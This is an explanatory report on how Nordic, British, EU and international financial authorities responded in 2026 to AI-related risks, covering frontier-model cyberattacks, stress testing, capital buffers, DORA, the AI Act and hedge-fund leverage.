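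In the Riksbank's *The financial sector is urged to take note* (2026), the two authorities had already urged firms on 1 July to read new recommendations from Sweden's National Cyber Security Centre, which is separate from the British body of the same name. One part is for policymakers and managers, and another gives detailed technical advice. Olof Sandstedt, who runs the Riksbank's financial stability department, said AI was as much a matter for management as for engineers. The centre wrote for organisations of all kinds, so a bank would still have to work out how the advice applied to, say, a payment system that has to run continuously.

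Neither Swedish announcement created a binding duty. The authorities "urged" firms and "called for" action, but set no deadline and did not require firms to report back. Swedish banks must still follow DORA, and Almenberg said resilience was a priority in his agency's supervision, so a bank that did nothing could expect questions from supervisors.

Nordea, the largest Nordic bank, moved its headquarters from Stockholm to Helsinki in 2018 and came under the ECB's supervision. It therefore had to submit a plan by 31 October, while its main Swedish competitors did not have to submit one for their business at home. This doesn't show that the competitors are less safe, since Sweden has only a few large banks and its authorities can quickly speak to all of them.

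Norway is outside the EU, but its central bank, Norges Bank, and its supervisor, Finanstilsynet, take part in the ESRB's work. Both supported the warning in Norges Bank's *The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) warns against frontier AI models*. They wrote that firms "must" follow the threat closely and keep control of their systems, including those run by suppliers. This wording was stronger than Sweden's, but it appeared in a news item with no deadline, and the authorities planned to follow up through ordinary supervision.

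In Norway, the July warning mostly confirmed what local bodies had already told firms. Finance Norway, an industry body, published advice on 24 April, within weeks of the release of Mythos Preview. Finanstilsynet discussed the risk on 4 May, and the national security authority did so on 12 May.

### AI in stress tests

The authorities wanted firms to include AI in both financial and cyber stress tests. A cyber stress test, unlike a financial one, measures how long a bank would take to restore its services.

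The FPC told firms to keep their stress tests, and their assumptions about which prices move together, up to date with the AI boom. Suppose an investor holds £60 million of shares and £40 million of government bonds, and shares fall by 30%. If bonds gain 5%, as they often have in a panic, the investor loses £16 million. If bonds fall by 10% because people have also stopped believing in AI-led growth, the investor loses £22 million. An investor with £20 million of its own money and £80 million of debt would survive the first loss but not the second. A stress test that assumes bonds will rise when shares fall could therefore miss the danger the Bank described.

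Buch suggested cyber exercises that simulate fast attacks on many systems at once, flaws with no patch yet, and failures at cloud suppliers. The ESAs pointed out that many emergency plans assume that only one system fails. If an attacker damages four systems at a bank whose only recovery team needs six hours to restore each one, the last comes back after 24 hours, and perhaps later if the systems depend on one another.

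The ECB's 2024 cyber stress test is a useful start, because it assumed that attackers had already got past a bank's defences and damaged its main databases. But a bank testing itself usually assumes that its suppliers and other banks can help. That assumption fails in a systemic attack, and only authorities can run a test in which everybody asks the same supplier for help at once. The ESRB promised to consider AI in future scenarios and testing, but gave no date.

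### Why the Bank left the countercyclical buffer at 2%

The countercyclical capital buffer is the FPC's main tool for strengthening banks or giving them relief as risks change. It is a percentage of *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. The FPC can raise the rate when risks build up, with the increase usually taking effect after a year, and can cut it at once in a crisis. It cut the rate from 1% to zero in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic.

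In June 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee left the countercyclical capital buffer rate at 2%. It acknowledged that global risks were elevated, but pointed to the low debts of British households and companies and to banks' results in past stress tests. Banks also showed no sign of cutting their lending to protect their capital. A rate of about 2% would let them absorb unexpected shocks and keep lending.

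There is a case for raising it. The FPC judged that several weaknesses had become more likely to cause trouble at the same time. An increase takes a year, so it has to come before a crisis, and banks can build capital more easily while they are healthy. The Bank's test of an AI crash left out stress in government bond markets, so it did not show whether banks' capital would be enough if bonds fell along with shares.

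The main objection concerns which banks would have to hold more capital, because the British buffer rate applies to each bank in proportion to how much of its lending is in Britain. In an example that ignores the buffers set by other countries, two banks each have £200 billion of risk-weighted assets.

| | Mostly lends in Britain | Mostly serves markets abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant lending in Britain | 90% | 10% |
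| Buffer at a rate of 2% | £3.6 billion | £0.4 billion |
| Buffer at a rate of 3% | £5.4 billion | £0.6 billion |

A higher rate would require the domestic lender to hold £1.8 billion more capital and the other bank only £0.2 billion more, although the other bank is more likely to have lent to hedge funds that own AI shares. The FPC made a similar criticism of the buffer's counterpart in the leverage ratio and wants to remove that counterpart. A higher rate would protect domestic lenders against a British recession that followed a crash, but they had already passed tests of comparable recessions.

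Holding more capital would also do little against cyberattacks, and a bank might have to choose between that and spending more on engineers.

The decision to keep the buffer rate at 2% was therefore defensible, mainly because the buffer is a poor tool for the risks that AI had added. It would be easier to accept if the FPC had already had a better tool for hedge fund borrowing, but in the summer of 2026 it was still working on one. On 26 November the committee kept the rate at 2% again, for the same reason, according to Yicai's *英国央行：将逆周期缓冲资本率维持在2%不变* (2026). By then it had also seen AI shares fall sharply with little damage outside the stock market.

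### The authorities' assessments up to December 2026

At the end of August, Bailey, as chair of the Financial Stability Board, told the finance ministers of the G20 group of large economies that AI had changed the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks. He ranked this danger above every other concern about financial stability, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*. In July the Bank had not ranked cyberattacks above a market crash. The NCSC had not yet seen a marked rise in attacks that used AI when Bailey gave his warning, so the new ranking was based more on what the models could do than on damage they had done.

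The Bank repeated its cyber warning in the November Financial Stability Report and pointed to the rapid development of open-weight models, Morningstar reported. The FPC also considered what might happen if many AI agents in different firms reacted to the same information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It still feared that several shocks could hit at once, now from energy, government debt and the financing of AI, Financial News reported.

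The Bank told firms in July to start planning for quantum-safe encryption. In November it asked them, for the first time in one of these reports, to give priority to replacing the core algorithms that protect their systems, according to Zhao (赵, 2026) in *英国央行拟下调银行资本要求*, an article for the Chinese news service Cailian Press. The ECB was planning a separate letter to banks on the subject. Neither authority has explained whether banks should put this work or faster patching first when they can't do both.

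The ECB wrote in its November review that rising cyber threats and heavy reliance on a few suppliers were adding to operational risk. The review included a special feature on AI and cyberattacks.

By early December some people wanted the authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies, Clancy (2026) reported in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*. Acting on patching is more promising, because one better patch from a large supplier can save thousands of banks the same work. Quick answers are riskier if they mean banks test less.

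The ESRB raised its rating of systemic cyber risk to "severe" in June and then promised to reassess the threat every quarter. On 4 December the Greek news site iefimerida reported that the ESRB had warned again, this time of a possible "triple shock" to the European financial system, with cyberattacks and AI among the causes.

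## Whether regulation is falling behind

People who complain that regulation lags behind AI can mean that no rule covers a risk, that a rule applies too late, or that supervisors lack the skill or data to apply it.

Suppose a software supplier leaves a known flaw unfixed for months, and attackers use it to break into ten banks. If no law obliges suppliers to fix known flaws, legislators have to pass one. If the law exists but only applies from next year, the authorities can try to persuade suppliers to comply early. If it already applies but the supervisor has nobody who can tell whether a repair works, the supervisor needs better staff, because another law would only give the same staff more to check.

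| | Is a rule missing? | Does it apply too late? | Do supervisors lack skill or data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Mostly no, except on attacks that hit many firms at once | Yes, for software makers | Partly |
| Borrowing by hedge funds | Partly | Yes, for the planned British rules | Yes, especially on offshore funds |
| Debt for data centres | Mostly no for banks, largely yes for private lenders | Unclear | Yes |

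### What EU law requires on cyber risk

In its warning, the ESRB cited three EU laws: DORA for financial firms, the AI Act for AI developers and users, and the Cyber Resilience Act for makers of software and devices.

DORA requires financial firms to:

- know what technology they use, protect it, watch for intruders and plan how to recover, with the board ultimately responsible;
- report major incidents to their supervisor, usually within 24 hours of discovering them;
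- test their most important systems every year and, if they are large enough, undergo a test that imitates a real attack at least every three years;
- control the risks from technology suppliers through contracts and exit plans.

These duties cover attacks by AI as well as attacks by people, so European banks already face rules on the subject. Their weakness is that the checks they require are slow compared with AI. DORA's detailed rules require banks to scan their most important systems for flaws at least once a week, but AI can now turn a known flaw into an exploit within hours. Bailey told the Treasury Committee that a leading model has a shelf life of only two or three months. At that rate, 12 to 18 generations of models would appear between two of the three-yearly tests. The scans and tests are minimum requirements, though, and supervisors can ask for more without a new law, as the ECB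 did in its July letter to banks.

The AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a phrase that does not have its usual financial meaning here. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, whatever its connection with banks. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks it poses across the EU, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to impose fines, normally of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide revenue.

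Protecting models from theft matters to banks because a stolen model could help attackers. The ESRB noted that the Act can also apply to developers outside the EU. But the Act does not require them to offer their best models to European banks, and it can do little about criminals who have already downloaded an open-weight model.

The Cyber Resilience Act is the clearest example of a rule that applies too late. It requires manufacturers to design their products securely and to deal with flaws after selling them. Manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting since September 2026. But the law applies in full only from December 2027, 17 months after the ESRB published its warning. If the length of software tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 19-fold over those 17 months.

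The delay was reasonable when the EU passed the law in 2024, because manufacturers needed time to redesign their products. The law also exempts volunteers who write open-source software without a commercial purpose. A company that sells a product containing their code still has to deal with flaws in that code. This division of work is sensible, but it depends on the company knowing what its product contains.

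The gap in the rules is clearer for attacks that disable many banks at once. Breeden pointed out that deposit insurance protects customers when a bank fails financially. She asked whether a bank should be able to take over another's basic functions after a cyberattack, as Ukrainian banks have prepared to do under the Power Banking programme. She also asked whether important firms should have to be able to rebuild their core systems from "bare metal", meaning empty computers. The Bank of England was still considering such measures in the summer of 2026.

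### The Digital Omnibus and credit scoring

The EU postponed part of the AI Act in 2026 through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July. The duties for *high-risk* AI systems were due to apply from August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

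The high-risk list includes AI that assesses whether a person should get credit and AI that prices life and health insurance. It excludes AI used for company loans or fraud detection. Banks using high-risk systems have 16 more months to comply. Developers will have to manage the systems' risks, check their training data and document how they work, while banks will have to keep records and have people oversee the systems.

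The IMF supported the delay. In *Euro Area Policies* (2026), an annual review of the euro area economy, IMF staff argued that the EU should set feasible deadlines and remove overlaps with other laws. They also suggested giving companies more room to experiment, as long as the Act kept its stricter rules for riskier uses. EU officials told the IMF that practical difficulties had prompted the amendment.

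The delay probably matters more to borrowers than to financial stability. A credit model could meet all these duties and still underestimate how many borrowers will default in a recession. But better records would have helped supervisors understand the "black box" loan decisions that worried Adrian at Sintra. Until December 2027, supervisors will have to use ordinary banking rules to get that information.

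The amendment did not postpone DORA or the Cyber Resilience Act, so it is poor evidence that the EU has weakened its defences against cyberattacks.

### What ECB and IMF officials said in June and July

On 17 June Christine Lagarde, who heads the ECB and chairs the ESRB, warned that AI could trigger financial crises and called for international governance modelled on the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons (Stan, 2026, *ECB's Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises*). She did not think Europe's own regulations could stop AI, according to Yellow's *Lagarde Urges Nuclear-Style AI Treaty After 109-Bank ECB Test*. A week earlier the head of the IMF, Kristalina Georgieva, had warned in Brussels that somebody could use models like Mythos against the financial system. The IMF had also pointed out that there was no global cybersecurity authority to coordinate a response.

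The comparison with nuclear weapons fits training AI better than it fits controlling finished models. Training a leading model takes large data centres and scarce chips, which inspectors could look for much as they look for uranium plants. But anyone who obtains the finished model can copy it in minutes. Since open-weight models are only about half a year behind the best closed ones in cyber skills, a treaty would have to cover training to do much good.

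In an interview on 24 June, which the ECB published on 2 July (Benoit and Jakubyszyn, 2026, *Interview with Les Échos*), Lagarde said that the means of defence against AI cyberattacks, and the money for them, "have yet to be found". Asked about the American order that had cut off access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, she said "we need an international framework", because one party's weakness eventually becomes everyone's.

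In the same interview, she described the financial sector as robust, with "no known risk of significant financial instability". The ESRB adopted its warning the next day. The two positions are compatible if she meant banks' capital when she called the sector robust and their computer systems when she discussed AI. Her remarks also suggest that she was not then especially worried about a crash in AI shares.

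At the ECB's forum in Sintra, from 29 June to 1 July, AI came up in almost every discussion. Reuters reported that many speakers feared officials had few tools to stop AI from disrupting finance. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo Global Management told the forum that AI would affect financial stability whether it did better or worse than expected. The central bankers left without a decision, according to The Next Web's *AI's hopes and fears take over the world's big central-bank gathering* (2026).

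Lagarde's and Georgieva's warnings were mainly about cyberattacks and access to models. The IMF's review of the euro area covered the rules for markets in more detail.

### Gaps in the rules on leverage

In a review completed on 26 June and discussed by the IMF's Executive Board on 13 July, IMF staff named a disorderly fall in AI-related assets as a possible trigger for a wider crisis. European banks and funds with large American holdings would lose money in such a fall. Euro area banks also borrow dollars for short periods and pass some of them on to hedge funds, so a shortage of dollars could spread the trouble.

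Elsewhere in the review, the staff found that European authorities knew too little about funds and other non-bank firms and had too little power over them. The staff had identified most of these weaknesses in 2025 and did not blame AI for them, but said a fall in AI shares could expose them.

The IMF wanted better data on heavily leveraged funds and on the credit lines and derivatives that connect them to banks. It also wanted the EU's markets authority, ESMA, to be able to tighten national measures on these funds and make other EU countries apply them. If Ireland capped a type of fund's leverage at three times its own money but Luxembourg did not, a manager could move the fund to Luxembourg and keep borrowing. With the new power, ESMA could prevent that, but it could not stop the manager from moving the fund to the Cayman Islands. Regulating the banks that lend to offshore funds is more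 promising.

The Bank of England published its discussion paper on gilt repo in September 2025 and planned to announce its preferred reforms in the first half of 2027, so choosing them alone would take 16 to 21 months. In July 2026, Benjamin told the Treasury Committee that doing nothing was not really an option, but that "these things will take time".

Some of that time was useful, because firms persuaded the Bank to consider all of a fund's trades together when it sets haircuts. But firms also have an interest in delay. When Yuan Yang, a committee member, raised the objection that haircuts might make gilts harder to trade and raise funding costs, Blyth called it "a very effective lobbying argument" that he would have made himself as a trader. He expected haircuts to reduce hedge funds' returns instead. That is plausible for a small haircut, but he gave no figures, and Yang noted that neither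 side had much quantitative evidence.

Bailey preferred to limit leverage through market rules like these rather than bank rules, but the planned reforms don't cover borrowing to buy shares.

### Who can limit AI debt

Financial regulators do not limit how much Meta or Oracle may borrow. This is mostly sensible, because these companies do not hold people's deposits, and their shareholders and lenders have good reason to watch their debts. Regulators can instead limit the risks that lenders take.

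International rules already limit how much a bank can lend to one borrower or group of connected borrowers, generally to 25% of its core capital. A bank with £40 billion of core capital can therefore lend such a group up to £10 billion. Suppose it has lent £8 billion to a hyperscaler and £3 billion to a vehicle that owns a data centre the hyperscaler rents. If the vehicle could not repay without that rent, the two may count as connected, which would put the bank £1 billion over the limit. The rule covers this risk in principle, but it works only if the bank and its supervisor understand how much the vehicle depends on its tenant.

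Private credit funds generally have no equivalent legal limit, and authorities know less about them. Randall Kroszner, an external member of the FPC, told the Treasury Committee in January 2023 that "the data is just not there" on private credit and similar lending. In July 2026 he said the situation was better but the Bank still did not have everything it needed. The stress test of private markets had given the Bank its first detailed data on these firms, and Benjamin said all the major ones had agreed to take part.

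But they took part voluntarily, and many have their headquarters abroad. A firm that cooperates in a calm year might be less willing to reveal losses on data-centre loans in a bad one. For now, regular, compulsory reporting would be more useful than a cap on lending, because regulators cannot choose a sensible cap until they know who holds the debt.

### The British dispute over technology-neutral rules

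British financial regulators mostly use *technology-neutral* rules, which specify the result a firm must achieve but not the method. For example, a bank must be able to restore payments within a time limit, whether a flood, an engineer's mistake or an attack by AI caused the failure.

In its January 2026 report on AI in financial services, the Treasury Committee criticised the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury for waiting to see what would happen. It said this approach exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm, according to BitDegree. It also found that regulators had not told firms clearly enough how existing rules applied to AI, and asked the FCA for detailed guidance by the end of 2026. Much of its complaint was therefore about unclear rules and slow regulators rather than the lack of an AI law.

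The Bank wrote to the committee about its work on AI on 1 April. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, had already ruled out special rules for AI in December 2025 because the technology changed "every three to six months", according to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025). The FCA must consult before it makes a rule, which often takes several months, according to City AM's *FCA chief*. If a rule took a year to write, the technology would change two to four times in that period at the rate Rathi described.

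This is a good argument against rules that describe a particular kind of AI, but a weaker one against rules that can last, such as a duty to record every order an AI agent places.

Accountability is a better argument for the existing rules. A bank that is responsible for the result cannot excuse itself by saying that no rule mentions the tool it used. Detailed requirements could even encourage a bank to meet each one and stop thinking about other dangers. Technology-neutral rules also let regulators respond quickly. The British authorities issued their joint statement on frontier AI in May, only weeks after the release of Mythos Preview, because the duties behind it already existed.

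The approach works less well for rules written on the assumption that a person makes the decisions. Breeden said at Sintra that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that regulators must keep asking whether technology-neutral rules are enough. Seers (2026), reporting the speech for Reuters, cited a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52% of finance firms already used agentic AI. But in another survey, cited by Lagarde in the autumn, only 5% of asset managers let AI make investment recommendations or trades with some autonomy.

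At the hearing on 14 July, Bobby Dean asked Bailey whether he still believed that existing frameworks were fine and regulators could be "technology-agnostic". Without answering yes or no, Bailey distinguished cyberattacks from banks' own use of AI, praised the committee's report on that use, and said very big questions about trading agents remained open. His answer is consistent with keeping technology-neutral rules for cyber risk while considering new ones for agents, but he did not commit the Bank to either.

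### Rathi's new tools and the Mills Review

Rathi agrees that the law is behind, but does not think that more of it is the main remedy. "Legislation will never keep up," he said on 24 June (Rathi, 2026, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*). He wanted the FCA to:

- use its powers over whole markets regularly instead of only in exceptional cases;
- help firms and markets adapt to new technology, as well as supervising them;
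- let competing firms share information about threats where competition law might otherwise discourage them;
- use AI agents as a "first responder" to spot market abuse in the billion rows of data it receives each day.

Sharing information is probably the most useful of these measures against cyberattacks, since a bank that discovers an attack can warn others within minutes. Using AI to monitor markets could ease the shortage of skilled supervisors, but if the AI agents all missed the same kind of abuse, the FCA might miss it too.

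Rathi gave buy now, pay later loans as an example of the FCA acting before the law changed. It took about six years to bring the loans within the FCA's remit. The example shows that a determined regulator can do something without a new law, but that customers may wait years for full protection.

AI may create a similar gap. A person who advises customers on pensions for a living normally needs the FCA's permission, but a general-purpose chatbot that answers the same questions may fall outside the FCA's remit. The Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned from Sheldon Mills, addressed this problem and appeared on 6 July, the day before the Bank's report (FCA, *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, 2026). It recommended that the FCA examine, within three to six months, the use of such chatbots for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt (Deloitte, *The future of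 AI regulation in UK financial services*). Mills also said that regulators would have to adopt AI themselves to keep pace, and called the situation an arms race (PYMNTS, *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance*).

The review was about consumers, but chatbots could also affect financial stability. If a rumour spread about a bank and a million customers asked the same chatbot whether to move their money, one bad answer could help start a run. Existing rules require banks to hold enough cash for sudden withdrawals, but they were not designed for customers who all get their advice from the same source.

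### Whether more rules would slow growth

Overly cautious rules on AI could also harm financial stability. If they delay useful AI, productivity grows more slowly, and governments find their debts harder to manage. Compliance costs small firms more relative to their size, which may leave the market to large ones.

So far the EU's AI Act does not seem to have held European banks back from adopting AI. Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's largest banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Rathi put adoption among British financial firms at more than 80%. The two figures come from different surveys, and neither measures how much each firm uses AI.

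In August, Lagarde told an audience in Geneva that a different obstacle, a lack of capital, was limiting European investment in AI because European companies rely mostly on bank loans, according to Euronews' *Overcome market fragmentation or miss the AI train, Lagarde warns the EU* (2026). Banks are often reluctant to lend to a young company that has few assets and may fail. Relaxing the rules on cyber risk or hedge funds would not solve that problem.

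Bailey rejected the idea that strict rules and growth are opposites, telling the Treasury Committee that "we will not get growth if we do not have financial stability". The IMF likewise supported simplifying EU financial rules, provided this did not weaken them.

The worry about growth is most convincing when applied to detailed rules on how firms use AI, because every firm that uses it has to pay to comply. It is a poor argument against minimum haircuts on gilt repo, which would reduce some hedge funds' profits but would not stop a bank from using AI to check documents or repair software.

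### International proposals and the position in December 2026

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has gone furthest in agreeing an international approach, but it cannot impose rules on firms. On 10 June it proposed 12 practices for financial firms that adopt AI, and "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to refer to them (FSB, 2026). Four concern how a firm governs AI as a whole, six the risks during development and use, and two cyber, technology and supplier risks, according to RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions*. The practices cover matters such as explaining a model's decisions and keeping people in control. Firms and others had until 22 July to comment (XBRL International, *FSB consults on responsible AI adoption in finance*, 2026).

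The FSB published its final report in October, as the Bank of Japan announced. The report still lists 12 practices, according to *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026). The FSB went from proposal to final text in four months, which is fast for an international body. The practices could help a bank that wants to use AI carefully, but they are addressed to firms and do not cover how authorities should deal with hedge fund leverage or data-centre debt.

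The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large, rich economies, were less specific. On 17 June, they asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's risks and opportunities further, and asked the group's cyber experts to share more information and identify good practice.

The main rules and proposals had reached these stages by early December:

| Rule or proposal | Position |
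|---|---|
| DORA | Applies |
| AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Applies, and the Commission can impose fines |
| AI Act, credit scoring | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties apply, the rest follows in December 2027 |
| British gilt repo reform | Preferred package due in the first half of 2027 |
| FSB practices on AI | Final, but not binding |

Meanwhile, officials became more worried about risks that build up across many firms. In a speech dated 1 October, *Where AI risks meet* (ECB, 2026), Lagarde said AI was testing regulators' ability to monitor such risks. Cornelia Holthausen, another ECB official, warned in November that rapid advances in AI threatened financial stability in several ways, according to Central Banking's *AI may be going too far, too fast* (2026).

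The FSB was also paying more attention to investment. In his August letter to the G20, Bailey had warned of a possible disorderly fall in markets (Bailey, 2026, *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*). At a meeting in Basel on 16 and 17 November, FSB members warned that the surge in AI debt could lead to defaults if AI companies' values or revenues fell short of expectations. They made AI a priority for 2027, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026).
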